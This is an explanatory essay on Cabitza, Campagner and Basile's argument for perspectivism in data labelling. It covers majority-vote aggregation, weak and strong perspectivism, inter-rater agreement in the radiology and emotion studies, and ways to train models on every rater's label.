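# "Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing": Cabitza, Campagner and Basile on Disagreement in Training Labels

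## What the paper argues about labels and disagreement

Perspectivism in machine learning is the view that developers should take account of disagreement among the people who label their data, instead of discarding it as error. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) argue for this view in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, published in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. They criticize the majority vote, the usual way to turn several people's answers into one official answer. They also distinguish a weak form of perspectivism, which still produces one answer, from a strong form, which keeps all the answers.

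### Where labels come from

In supervised learning, developers train a model on many objects that people have labeled, such as a scan labeled "abnormal" or a comment labeled "offensive". The model then predicts labels for new objects. The people who assign the labels are called raters (or annotators). The ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model.

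Labelling usually takes four steps. Developers collect the data and fix a list of permitted labels. Raters, who may be a few experts or a large online crowd, then label the objects. Finally, developers combine each object's labels into one, a step called aggregation. Basile (2020) describes annotating language data as a fairly standardised process in which several people label the same material, researchers measure how far they agree, and someone harmonises the result.

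Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020), in *As if sand were stone*, gave names to the two ends of the aggregation step. The diamond standard is the collection of all the labels from all the raters. The gold standard has exactly one label for each object. A reduction leads from the first to the second, a concept that Campagner, Ciucci and colleagues (2021), in *Ground truthing from multi-rater labeling with three-way decision and possibility theory*, introduced. If R is the set of raters and R(y) the set of those who gave label y to object x, then the majority reduction is

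maj(x) = the label y for which |R(y)| is largest.

A reduction can also return a distribution, which gives each label y the share |R(y)| / |R| of raters who chose it. Either way, the reduction loses some information unless there is only one rater, in which case the diamond and gold standards coincide.

Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile came to the problem of disagreement in training labels from different fields. Cabitza, of the University of Milano-Bicocca, has studied how doctors record and label cases. Campagner works at the Istituto Ortopedico Galeazzi, an orthopaedic research hospital in Milan, and wrote a doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference*, on learning from examples whose features or labels nobody knows exactly. Cabitza co-supervised it. Basile, of the University of Turin, works on language, and on hate speech in particular.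 Their different backgrounds help explain why "Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing" (2023) applies its argument both to plainly subjective tasks and to tasks that people commonly take to be objective, such as medical diagnosis.

### The case against the majority label

Developers can remove disagreement between raters in several ways. They can train the raters more closely, bring them together to settle disputed cases, or count votes afterwards without consulting anyone. Cabitza and colleagues call the vote count the fastest, cheapest and most frequent method. These practices all assume that each object has a right label, that a rater who departs from the majority has probably made a mistake, and that the judgment of many is usually better than that of one. Researchers accordingly speak of "label noise" or "annotation bias". Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research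 from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and they still describe a ground truth paradigm that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

Cabitza and colleagues reply that this picture could be wrong and may rest on two fallacies: that every example has a single correct interpretation, and that disagreement is bad and should always be avoided or reduced. Both come from Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), where they are the first two of seven "myths" about human annotation. Aroyo and Welty use the word "fallacy" mainly for the ideal of a single truth.

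Aroyo and Welty argued from examples, including a task in which raters read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms. For a sentence linking gadolinium agents to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis in patients with kidney failure, some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". By definition, "cause" means strict sufficient causality, while "side effect" means only that a condition may arise from a drug. But most experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed, and Aroyo and Welty concluded that the choice was a matter of opinion.

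Aroyo and Welty countered the second myth with two sentences about typhus. Every rater chose "treats" for the sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment. Raters disagreed about the other sentence, which mentioned that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used to control the insects that carry the disease. The amount of disagreement thus separated a clear sentence from a vague one, a difference that a majority label would have hidden. But disagreement can also mean that a rater is doing a poor job, so they marked as low quality any rater who persistently disagreed with the crowd and generally did not agree with any other rater.

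Cabitza and colleagues extend the list of reasons why raters differ. An object may be ambiguous or complex, or it may change over time. Categories may overlap, so that one object correctly belongs to several, which they call a "cumulative mess", a borrowed term. The task may demand close attention or a skill that few raters have. Several actions may be reasonable in the same situation, as in training a self-driving car. The list also includes faults in the rater, such as overconfidence, anchoring and other cognitive biases, and chance influences on judgment. Treating disagreement as noise therefore fits some of its causes fairly well.

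A gold standard set by majority vote can also represent the raters poorly. Suppose that three raters label three comments, and each is outvoted on a different one. The resulting gold standard matches no rater's full set of labels, although every label in it won a vote. With only two categories, the winning label is always chosen by at least half of those who voted on it, but with more categories it can be chosen by fewer than half. Cabitza and colleagues cite two of their own studies, one of radiologists and one of people judging facial emotions, as cases in which the majority represented its raters poorly.

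### Weak and strong perspectivism

A weak perspectivist, by the paper's definition, seeks "as many raters and annotations as possible" for each object, ideally weighing everyone's judgment equally. The developer then combines these labels and selects one for each object, mostly by some kind of majority vote. It also counts as weak perspectivism when experts discuss a case and summarise their views in one verdict, even if they never write down separate labels, provided that everyone involved could express an opinion.

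Like the weak form, strong perspectivism begins by gathering labels, or several data about each class, but researchers then "keep them all in the subsequent phases of training or benchmarking". Either phase is enough, so a team that trains on majority labels but tests its model against every rater's label meets the definition. Later writers have drawn the line between the two forms elsewhere. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, for instance, limits the weak form to collecting and analysing the separate labels.

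Take ten raters who judge whether a comment is offensive, and suppose that six say yes and four say no.

| Approach | Labels gathered | What goes into training or testing | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard from one rater | 1 | That rater's label, whichever it is | Any sign that people differ |
| Weak, by simple majority | 10 | "Offensive" | The four dissenting labels and the narrowness of the vote |
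| Strong, with every label | 10 | Six labels "offensive" and four "not offensive", each with its rater | Nothing that the raters supplied |
| Strong, with a soft label | 10 | 60% "offensive", 40% "not offensive" | Who gave which label |

The weak route also ends in a gold standard, but the label is better founded than a single rater's. The reduction need not be a plain count. If the six raters each report a confidence of 0.5 and the four a confidence of 0.9, a confidence-weighted vote gives 3.0 to "offensive" and 3.6 to "not offensive", so the label becomes "not offensive". A stricter developer may require what Cabitza and colleagues call a qualified majority, one that is either statistically significant or overwhelming. Six to four is neither. Ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 75% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for a two-way choice,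 and ten of those 12 would have to agree for the majority to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The choice matters again when developers test the model. If it predicts "not offensive" for this comment, that counts as an error like any other when they score it against the majority label, but the full set of labels shows that four of the ten people gave the same answer.

Weak perspectivism is close to existing practice. Taking the majority label from three raters differs from it mainly in the number of raters, and Cabitza and colleagues classify much of the earlier work on crowdsourcing as weak perspectivism. The larger change they propose is strong perspectivism.

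### Six claimed benefits

Four of the six benefits listed in the paper are empirical claims, which an experiment could show to be false. Developers may extract useful knowledge from disagreement, especially for borderline cases. They may build models that learn typical patterns of human error and use these to support decisions. They may improve performance and robustness by training on uncertain or soft labels. Models that represent uncertainty may also give decision makers better advice, raise their trust, and possibly reduce automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine uncritically) and loss of skill. Measuring accuracy alone is not enough to test the claim about advice, because it concerns the people who use a model.

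One benefit is ethical. The majority label makes the larger group's opinion look like objective advice, whereas perspectivism aims to give a voice to people who hold a minority view or feel intimidated in collective debates. A reader may accept this reason even if training on every label doesn't improve accuracy. The remaining benefit is conceptual. Perspectivism offers a theoretical basis for accepting that some phenomena do not reduce to a single category, although this is perhaps more a premise of perspectivism than a result of it.

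The list is in some tension with itself, because the same minority label can be a voice that deserves a hearing or a human error that a model should learn to predict. Cabitza and colleagues notice this and add the condition that it must be plausible to define "errors" by minority stances at all. The list also suits strong perspectivism better than weak perspectivism. Cabitza and colleagues introduce it by saying that a perspectivist approach has to preserve the multiplicity of labels instead of removing it by majority vote or consensus, but weak perspectivism removes it in its last step. When experts meet to reach a single verdict, an intimidated participant may stay silent.

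Cabitza, Campagner and Basile concede three drawbacks to their approach. Using many raters takes time and money, which is a serious obstacle in medicine. Most standard learning methods expect one label per object. Validation is also harder without a single ground truth to score against.

### From disagreement to the absence of a correct label

Disagreement among raters does not prove that no single label is correct. Ten doctors may disagree about whether a growth is malignant, and a later biopsy may show that four of them were right. To conclude that no single label is correct, one needs a further premise, either that the category depends on the judgment of the people who apply it, as "offensive" arguably does, or that its definition does not settle the case. Aroyo and Welty used the count of raters' votes to pick out the gadolinium sentence, but they supplied such a premise by examining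 the sentence and the two definitions.

In their 2023 paper, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile warn that an object may be so complex that most raters get it wrong and the real experts are a minority. This warning presupposes a right answer, whereas they doubt that ambiguous texts have just one. Both are good objections to an unexamined majority vote, but they call for different remedies. Finding the better raters and giving them more weight makes sense for a hard diagnosis, but there may be no better raters for an ambiguous joke.

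Two earlier works by the same researchers take the first view. *As if sand were stone* includes a measure called the "degree of fineness", which estimates what fraction of a gold standard's labels match the theoretically correct ones, though these are usually unknown. The measure makes sense only if correct labels exist. Campagner likewise assumes in the thesis that exactly one label is correct but unknown. In one example, a rater looks at a poor photograph of an animal and gives "horse" a possibility of 1, "pony" 0.8, "zebra" 0.5 and "dog" 0. The animal is one of the first three, and the numbers express how plausible each is. For the comment with ten raters, a soft label of 60% and 40% would look the same under both views, but under the first, the split is evidence about the correct label, whereas a perspectivist about offensiveness would want a model to learn the split itself.

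Cabitza and colleagues leave open how to build models that separate subjectivity from error, and when such a separation is possible at all. They conclude only that single-truth assumptions "can fall short of capturing the necessary complexity" of a phenomenon. They do not claim that truth never exists, and their position is much more moderate than that of Aroyo and Welty, who consider truth outside mathematics "entirely relative". For now, they do not even dispute that a decision-support system should output a single label.

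Cabitza, Campagner and Basile credit the signatories of the Perspectivist Data Manifesto with the call to create and distribute non-aggregated datasets, which give every rater's labels. The manifesto is a collaborative initiative to promote perspectivist research in AI, and a biographical note in Basile (2024), *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP*, names Basile among its main proponents. The paper presents its own recommendations as complementary to this call. For example, it recommends that developers let raters choose several labels or "none of these", recruit raters of varied background and skill, and report who the raters were and how they worked.

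### The 2021 preprint and the 2023 paper

The argument first circulated as a preprint with the same title, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021). The preprint had a fourth author, Michael Fell of the University of Turin, and used the name "data perspectivism". Both versions define weak and strong perspectivism in nearly the same way. The 2023 paper is shorter but adds the two fallacies and the authors' radiology and emotion studies. It refers readers to the preprint as an extended version.

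The preprint includes a section, left out of the 2023 conference paper, on what Basile and colleagues call the intersubjectivity spectrum. They regard "objective" and "subjective" as ideal extremes that no real judgment reaches, and place every phenomenon between them according to how far people agree about it. A phenomenon's position should then help a developer choose between the weak and the strong approach. This would partly supply the missing premise, except that the preprint attributes low agreement both to the ambiguity of the object and to the competence the task demands of raters, so a hard diagnosis and an ambiguous joke could fall at the same point on the spectrum. The conference paper still mentions "low-intersubjectivity tasks" in its research agenda but doesn't define them.

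The preprint also has a glossary and a table that sorts training methods into weak and strong. The table lists copying each object once per label as a weak method, but the text of both versions describes it as the easiest way to be a strong perspectivist. The later version omits one of the preprint's open problems. Basile and colleagues had asked whether a model trained on the majority label predicts better than a vote among models each trained on one rater's labels.

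## How far raters agree with one another and with the majority

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile support their criticism of majority labels with their own measurements from two studies. In one, 13 radiologists judged knee scans, and in the other, 198 students judged the emotions in photographs of faces. Their 2023 paper summarises agreement in both studies with Krippendorff's alpha, which is easy to mistake for the share of cases on which raters agree.

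### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who guess will sometimes give the same label. Alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that researchers observe (Do) with the disagreement they would expect if the raters had handed out the same labels at random (De):

α = 1 − Do / De

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa, the other common measure, also corrects for chance agreement.

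In the radiology study, *The Elephant in the Machine* (Cabitza, Campagner, Albano and colleagues, 2020), pairs of radiologists gave the same label 82% of the time, so the observed disagreement, Do, is 0.18. About 55% of the scans were normal and 45% abnormal. Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so the expected disagreement, De, is 0.495. Alpha is then 1 − 0.18/0.495, or about 0.64. The published value is 0.63, though one later passage gives 0.65.

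Alpha depends on how common each label is. If nine scans in ten had been normal, chance alone would have produced 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement, and the radiologists' 82% agreement would have given an alpha of zero. A low alpha can therefore come from a set of cases dominated by one label as well as from confused raters, which makes alphas from different tasks hard to compare.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as high. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom the measure is named, recommended relying on data only above 0.8, drawing tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, and discarding anything lower. The radiologists' 0.63 would be discarded under his rule, but it counts as "substantial" on an older and more popular scale, where 0.61 is enough for that label.

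### Thirteen radiologists and their majority

The radiologists, all specialists in muscles and bones, labelled scans from MRNet, a public dataset from Stanford University, as normal or abnormal and stated how confident they were. The researchers took MRNet's own labels as correct and compared the radiologists' answers with them. The average radiologist matched those labels 81% of the time. The majority answer matched them 86% of the time and was wrong in the other 61 cases. In 25 of these (6% of all cases), at least 10 of the 13 radiologists chose the wrong label.

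The 2023 paper gives 427 images and an alpha of 0.76, while the original study gives 417 images and an alpha of 0.63. In *As if sand were stone*, which uses the same data, Cabitza and colleagues say that they slipped in five copies of each of two scans to check whether the radiologists were consistent. This accounts for the ten extra images, and the published percentages fit the total of 427.

Of the two alphas, the 0.63 measures agreement among the radiologists and the 0.76 most likely measures agreement with the majority, although the 2023 paper doesn't describe the calculation. The 0.76 comes from a passage about how well the majority represents its raters, where Cabitza and colleagues add that no radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. *As if sand were stone* reports that each radiologist matched the majority of the others 87% of the time on average, which becomes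 about 0.74 when corrected for chance as above. If the 0.76 does measure agreement with the majority, it hardly supports the 2023 paper's conclusion that the majority "poorly represented everyone involved", since the typical radiologist agreed with it in almost nine cases out of ten.

The majority's errors are more troubling. Suppose that each radiologist is right 81% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least seven of the 13 are wrong about the same scan is

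Σ (k = 7 to 13) C(13, k) × 0.19^k × 0.81^(13−k) ≈ 0.005.

If the radiologists had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been wrong in about two of the 427 cases, but it was wrong in 61. A wrong majority of ten or more would have occurred about once in 100,000 cases, but it occurred 25 times. So the mistakes were not independent. Perhaps they clustered on hard scans, which most of the radiologists misread, or perhaps some of MRNet's labels are wrong and the majority was right. Both may be true. Cabitza and colleagues favour the first explanation, saying that doctors fail more often on difficult cases "almost by definition", but their study takes the reference labels as given, so it cannot rule out the second.

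Larger majorities were more often right. At least ten radiologists agreed in 322 cases, and they were wrong in 25 of them, about 8%. In the other 105 cases the majority was smaller, and it was wrong in 36, about 34%. A gold standard doesn't record the size of the majority, so there is good reason to keep the votes even if every scan has exactly one correct label.

The radiologists' confidence was a weaker guide, since 57% of the wrong labels came with the highest levels of confidence. This is a problem for the "weighted reliability score" that *The Elephant in the Machine* proposes as a replacement for alpha, because the score treats a rater's stated confidence as the probability that the rater did not guess. The score then discounts each agreement by the chance that the shared label is wrong. For two raters who are both 81% accurate, the shared label is right with probability 0.81² / (0.81²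 + 0.19²), or about 95%. The 13 radiologists scored 0.58, or 0.45 when a statistical model estimated their accuracy. Giving less credit for agreement on a wrong answer is sensible, but the 95% again assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which the study's results contradict.

### Emotions in faces

Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli (2022), in *The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition*, asked master's students to rate seven emotions, from 1 (absent) to 5 (very intense), in each of 30 close-up stills of people in an online class. One group of 101 saw only the stills. Another 97 first watched the silent 28-second video the stills came from, in which a professor wakes a sleeping student and laughs it off. In a separate experiment, 51 other students watched the video and then rated a series in which five images appeared twice, which let the researchers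 measure how consistently each student rated the same image.

| Alpha for | Different raters, stills only | Different raters, after the video | Same rater, same image twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest emotion or emotions | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Relative weight of all emotions | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Enjoyment | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Sadness | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Anger | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
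| Disgust | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Contempt | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Surprise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Fear | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All 18 alphas between different raters fall below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.67. Three of them are not significantly below it, though the study's discussion counts them as above it. The video raised agreement by a statistically significant amount on six of the nine measures, by 0.08 at most.

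In 2023 Cabitza and colleagues cited this study for the claim that raters matched the majority less than half the time, with an average alpha of 0.44. The study doesn't report how often raters matched the majority, and an alpha of 0.44 doesn't imply that they did so less than half the time. With two equally common labels, that alpha corresponds to 72% raw agreement between raters, and with seven, to 52%. The study does report 0.44 for enjoyment, disgust and contempt in the group that saw only stills, but as a measure of agreement between raters, not with the majority. The claim may rest on an unpublished calculation. The published numbers do show that agreement was low.

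These students do not seem unusual compared with the raters of other emotion datasets. Cabitza and colleagues listed 18 such datasets (their text says 16) and found a reliability figure for only six. One of the six was a raw percentage, uncorrected for chance. None reached 0.8, and four were below 0.67. Creators of these datasets don't usually publish each rater's labels, so outsiders cannot calculate the missing figures.

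### The intersubjectivity spectrum

In their 2021 preprint, Cabitza and colleagues place phenomena on a spectrum according to how much people agree about them. The radiology and emotion studies can be placed on this spectrum. The radiologists' alpha of 0.63 is higher than the 0.47 for contempt but slightly lower than the 0.66 for anger, both from ratings by students who had seen the video.

The spectrum of subjectivity is better read as a measure of how much raters differ than of why they differ. Raters agreed slightly less on whether a knee scan is abnormal than on whether a stranger looks angry, yet few people would call the knee scan the more subjective matter. Part of the difference may come from how common each category was, and part from how hard the task was.

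The 2023 paper names medicine as a "seemingly objective" discipline in which raters often disagree, but some of its evidence is weaker than it suggests. The paper mentions "poor agreement" among clinicians describing ECGs or surgical operations they had attended. In *As if sand were stone*, Cabitza and colleagues report an alpha no higher than 0.6 for three ECGs of medium complexity, and below 0.8 for surgeons reporting on the same operation. An alpha a little under 0.8 is poor only by a strict standard.

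The 2023 paper also cites a study as finding over 50% disagreement "in the identification of Parkinson", but that study measured disagreement about sleep stages, not about who had Parkinson's disease. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), 36 experts, in panels of three, divided night-time recordings of 12 patients into stages of sleep. At least one expert dissented on 4,543 of the 10,349 half-minute segments, or 44%. Disagreement was higher on the recordings of the three patients with Parkinson's than on those of healthy people, which may explain the larger figure.

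Cabitza and colleagues are right that discussion did not remove all the disagreement. The experts reviewed each disputed segment in turn, gave reasons citing the scoring guidelines, and could read the others' reasons without knowing who had written them. After three rounds, 1,667 segments remained in dispute, 37% of those disputed at the start and 16% of all segments.

### Error and legitimate difference

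Counting wrong majorities, as the radiology study does, requires assuming that each scan has a correct label. The study is therefore evidence that majorities make mistakes, but it doesn't show that knees lack a correct diagnosis. In *As if sand were stone*, Cabitza and colleagues say that disagreement seldom comes from one rater being less skilled, and more often from ambiguity in what is being rated, which allows different but equally plausible readings. That may be true of some scans, but their own analysis always counts one of two conflicting readings as an error.

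The emotion study has no reference labels, so it cannot count errors. Its low alphas could arise because a still photograph often fits several emotions equally well, but also because raters were careless or each student used the five-point scale differently. If the label means what the person in the picture felt, there may be a correct answer that the viewers could not see. The spread of answers is a result in its own right if the label means how the face looks to other people. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that nobody can speak of accuracy in this technology, because there is no reliable reference. Yet they also say that the video improved the students' ability to identify the emotions expressed, which presupposes that some answers were better than others.

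A rater with a settled perspective should give the same answer twice, even if other people disagree with it, and the repeated images partly test this. For single emotions, students agreed with themselves more than different students agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.42 for enjoyment, for instance, when both groups had seen the video), which may reflect stable personal differences. But for the relative weight of all emotions, the two figures were almost identical, at 0.41 and 0.42, so a student's second answer was about as close to the first as another student's answer was. Much of the variation on that measure looks like indecision. The comparison is rough because it involves different students and only five repeated images.

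Discussion is another way to sort disagreements. Schaekermann and colleagues found that segments were most likely to stay in dispute when experts differed over whether a feature, such as slow-wave activity, was present. Experts were also more likely to disagree when they had set their signal filters differently, so some of them were in effect seeing different images. Disagreement of this kind reflects neither a mistake nor a point of view, and a developer could remove it by standardizing the display settings. Reaching consensus doesn't necessarily mean that somebody had been wrong, since experts can also talk each other into an error, and the study had no independent answer to check against.

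In 2023 Cabitza and colleagues left open how to tell legitimate disagreement from error. They expect some disagreement to belong to the task and some to come from "errors, inattention or negligence". Until developers can separate the two, those who keep every label will also keep careless ones. Cabitza and colleagues also want a framework that weighs the richness of many labels against their reliability, because agreement measures capture only the noise.

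### How many raters, and at what cost

Cabitza and colleagues suggest that developers either use at least 12 raters for two-way tasks or estimate how accurate their raters are and recruit enough of them for the majority to be more accurate than any human. Small panels are often decided by a single vote: *The Elephant in the Machine* puts the share of one-vote majorities at 75% for three raters, 63% for five and 55% for seven. These figures treat each rater's vote as a coin toss, so they describe the most evenly disputed cases rather than a typical dataset.

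The radiology results show a limit to what a larger panel can achieve. Cabitza and colleagues calculated that ten raters with 81% accuracy would be enough to produce a gold standard that is 95% correct, though they warned that this estimate was optimistic. The panel of 13 radiologists reached 86%. A significant majority shows that raters are not choosing at random, but they may still share a mistake, and adding more people with the same training would do little to correct it.

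This is one reason to recruit raters who differ in culture, expertise and skill, which the 2023 paper also advises. Varied panels will probably agree less. In the sleep study, panels that mixed more and less experienced experts disagreed more. A developer who follows this advice shouldn't aim for a high alpha.

The paper also asks developers to report how many raters they used, the raters' profession and experience, what they were paid, what instructions they received, how long the work took and the conditions they worked under. It also asks for a chance-corrected measure of agreement and the method used to produce the final labels. Cabitza and colleagues suggest recording how confident each rater was and how difficult they found each case. Developers can collect most of this information with little effort.

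Expert raters are expensive, so on a fixed budget, using more raters per item means labelling fewer items. Schaekermann and colleagues paid each sleep expert $112.50 to score one night's recording and review the disputed segments. Three experts for each of 12 recordings cost $4,050. Twelve experts per recording would have cost $16,200, and radiologists would presumably charge more.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off in test data. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to see which combinations gave reproducible comparisons between models. On every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring the models. The adequate design with the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item, so 1,000 ratings would cover fewer than 100 items. The Decoder, a news site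 that covered the study, contrasts this with the usual three to five raters. The best split depends on how the models are scored. A developer who only wants to compare models with the majority label should use many items and few raters for each, while one who wants to capture the range of opinion needs more raters and can manage with fewer items.

The number of raters needed also depends on what a model should learn about disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a dataset in which 100 raters per item had judged how one sentence relates to another, and trained models on different numbers of those labels. About ten raters per item gave most of the achievable improvement in matching the overall distribution of labels. Predicting which items would divide people took 20 to 50.

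Twelve raters is therefore reasonable for some purposes and too few for others. Pandita and colleagues prefer a similar number, more than ten, for a different reason. They ask whether another sample of raters would rank the models the same way, and raters could pass that test even if they all misread the same scans.

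## What happens when models are trained and tested on every label

A team that has collected ten labels for each object still has to decide whether to train a model on all of them or combine them into one label first. In the 2021 preprint, Cabitza and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which models trained on non-aggregated labels showed "a better prediction capability". Whether such studies support a general claim depends on what the researchers compared and which labels they treated as correct when scoring the models.

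### Four ways to train on every label

In the earlier example, six of ten raters called a comment offensive. A model estimates the probability p that the comment is offensive, and training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. The loss used for classification is usually cross-entropy. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the cross-entropy for this comment is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty that the comment is offensive, even though four raters disagreed.

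A soft label of 60% and 40% changes the loss to

L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero when 0.6(1 − p) = 0.4p, so p = 0.6. The slope is negative below that value and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the raters' split.

Copying the comment once per label leads to the same place. Six copies carry the label "offensive" and four "not offensive", and their total loss is

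−6 ln p − 4 ln(1 − p) = 10 L(p),

which is again lowest at 60%. The factor of ten is harmless if every object has ten labels. If some objects have only two, the comment counts five times as much as they do, unless the developer divides each copy's weight by the number of labels.

An ensemble combines many models. In one version, the developer creates 100 training sets, draws one of the comment's ten labels for each set, and trains a model on each. About 60 of the models learn from the label "offensive". If the models vote and the developer reports only the winner, the minority label is still lost, but after training instead of before it. Reporting the split among the models would preserve it. Another version trains a separate model for each rater or group of raters.

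The last method uses one model with several outputs, one for each rater and one for the majority. The outputs share the layers that process the text. In a simple form, the loss is

ℓ(majority label, p₀) + Σⱼ ℓ(yⱼ, pⱼ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, yⱼ is the label from rater j, pⱼ is the prediction for that rater and p₀ is the prediction for the majority. For the comment, training pulls six of the rater outputs towards "offensive" and four away from it. The model can thus learn who tends to object to what, which a soft label does not record. But separate outputs become impractical when thousands of raters label a few objects each. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, describe newer models that solve this by representing each rater as a list of numbers and combining it with a representation of the text.

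Cabitza and colleagues concede that a poor fit with standard learning methods is a drawback, and its extent varies across these methods. Copying needs no new software, and an ensemble can use any ordinary classifier but requires training it many times. Soft labels require a loss that accepts a distribution, a small change for a neural network. Predicting each rater requires a different model and enough labels from each person.

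### The preprint's inconsistency about copying

The preprint's text treats copying as a strong method, but its table lists "Object Replication/Weighting" as weak and learning from soft labels as strong. With cross-entropy loss, the two methods minimise the same function up to a constant factor, so one cannot be weak and the other strong. Copying is strong by the preprint's definition, because all ten labels enter the training.

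The most likely explanation is that the table merges two procedures. Its description covers copying or weighting objects by the number of labels, but also weighting them by "some measure of disagreement". A developer who weights by disagreement may keep the majority label and let disputed objects count for less. This method is weak because the comment would still be labelled "offensive", with a loss of −w ln p for some small weight w, and training would still push p towards 1. The table is untidy elsewhere too, since the work that the text cites for copying appears under both weak replication and strong ensembles.

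A better reason to hesitate about copying, which the preprint doesn't give, is that some classifiers, such as support vector machines, minimise the hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. If f is the model's score for "offensive", each "offensive" copy has a loss of max(0, 1 − f) and each "not offensive" copy has a loss of max(0, 1 + f). With six "offensive" copies and four "not offensive" ones, the average loss between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 1. A score of 1 would also be optimal if all ten raters had said "offensive". A developer can therefore train on every label and still get a model that reflects only the majority label.

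### The hate-speech experiments

One of the three studies behind the claim of better prediction is Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020). *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) describes it together with an earlier experiment, in which the same team measured how polarised the raters were about each message. The researchers removed highly polarised messages from the training data and gave more weight to the less polarising ones. The resulting model detected hate speech better, which Basile takes as a sign that subjectivity tends to confuse a classifier. The team needed every rater's labels to measure polarisation, but the gain came from removing the disputed messages or giving them less weight, whereas a strong perspectivist would want to learn from them.

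The 2020 study is closer to strong perspectivism. Akhtar, Basile and Patti automatically extracted different perspectives from the raters' labels and trained a separate classifier on each. They also built an "inclusive" classifier that took all the perspectives into account, including those of a minority, and Basile reports that it worked better than all the others. He gives no scores in this summary, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

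The preprint also cites a 2021 paper by Basile that supports a different benefit, making a dataset easier to interpret. According to Cabitza and colleagues, Basile grouped the raters of a hate-speech corpus by how similarly they labelled, and the groups helped to identify social and demographic traits that crowdsourcing usually hides. This is not evidence of better prediction.

### Three reductions on medical and synthetic data

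Campagner and colleagues (2021) give fuller numbers in an article later included in Campagner's doctoral thesis. They proposed alternatives to the majority vote that retain more of the raters' uncertainty, and trained ensembles on labels drawn using these methods. For the comment with six votes to four, the main options give the following results.

| Reduction | Result for the comment | Chance of drawing "offensive" for training |
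|---|---|---|
| Majority | "Offensive" | 100% |
| Vote shares | 60% and 40% | 60% |
| Possibility | "Offensive" 1, "not offensive" 0.67 | 67% |
| Three-way | Both labels remain open | 50% |

The possibility reduction divides each label's count by the largest count. To draw a label, the algorithm picks a random threshold between 0 and 1, then chooses with equal probability among the labels that reach it. Both labels reach two thirds of the thresholds and only "offensive" reaches the rest, so the chance of drawing "offensive" is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The three-way reduction accepts the majority label if its share reaches a set level, 73% in the experiments, and otherwise leaves the label undecided. The "overwhelming majority" option uses the same level, but if the share is too low, it uses a distribution that favours the leading label. Campagner and colleagues defined the plain vote shares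 but did not test them.

Only one of the six datasets had real multiple raters: 617 microscope images in which 11 people had looked for tumour cells circulating in the blood. For two public datasets, on breast cancer and diabetes, the researchers simulated 11 raters with decision trees. The other three were synthetic, with 21 simulated raters each, of whom 10%, 25% or 50% guessed at random while the rest were right about 95% of the time. The baseline was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, trained on majority labels. Mean accuracy with the largest number of raters was:

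| Dataset | Raters | Majority | Overwhelming majority | Three-way | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 9 | 87% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 89% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Diabetes | 9 | 71% | 79% | 77% | 78% |
| Synthetic, 10% guessing | 19 | 88% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Synthetic, 25% guessing | 19 | 82% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| Synthetic, 50% guessing | 19 | 61% | 67% | 65% | 71% |

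Campagner and colleagues report that, at these numbers of raters, all the alternatives did significantly better than the majority and did not differ significantly from one another. With three raters, the advantage was small or absent on several datasets. On the tumour cells, for instance, the majority and two of the three alternatives all reached 86%.

The comparison changes the model as well as the labels. The researchers trained a single random forest on the majority labels but used an ensemble of forests for the alternatives, and they partly attribute the better scores to the ensemble. The tumour-cell data give some reason to think the ensemble mattered. With nine raters, the average alpha was 0.96, which implies that at most about 4% of the images had a majority below the 73% level. Training labels for the three-way method could therefore differ from majority labels on only a few images,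 yet accuracy rose by four points. But all four methods scored the same on every dataset when there was only one rater, so extra forests alone may add little. A majority-label ensemble of the same size would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the ensemble.

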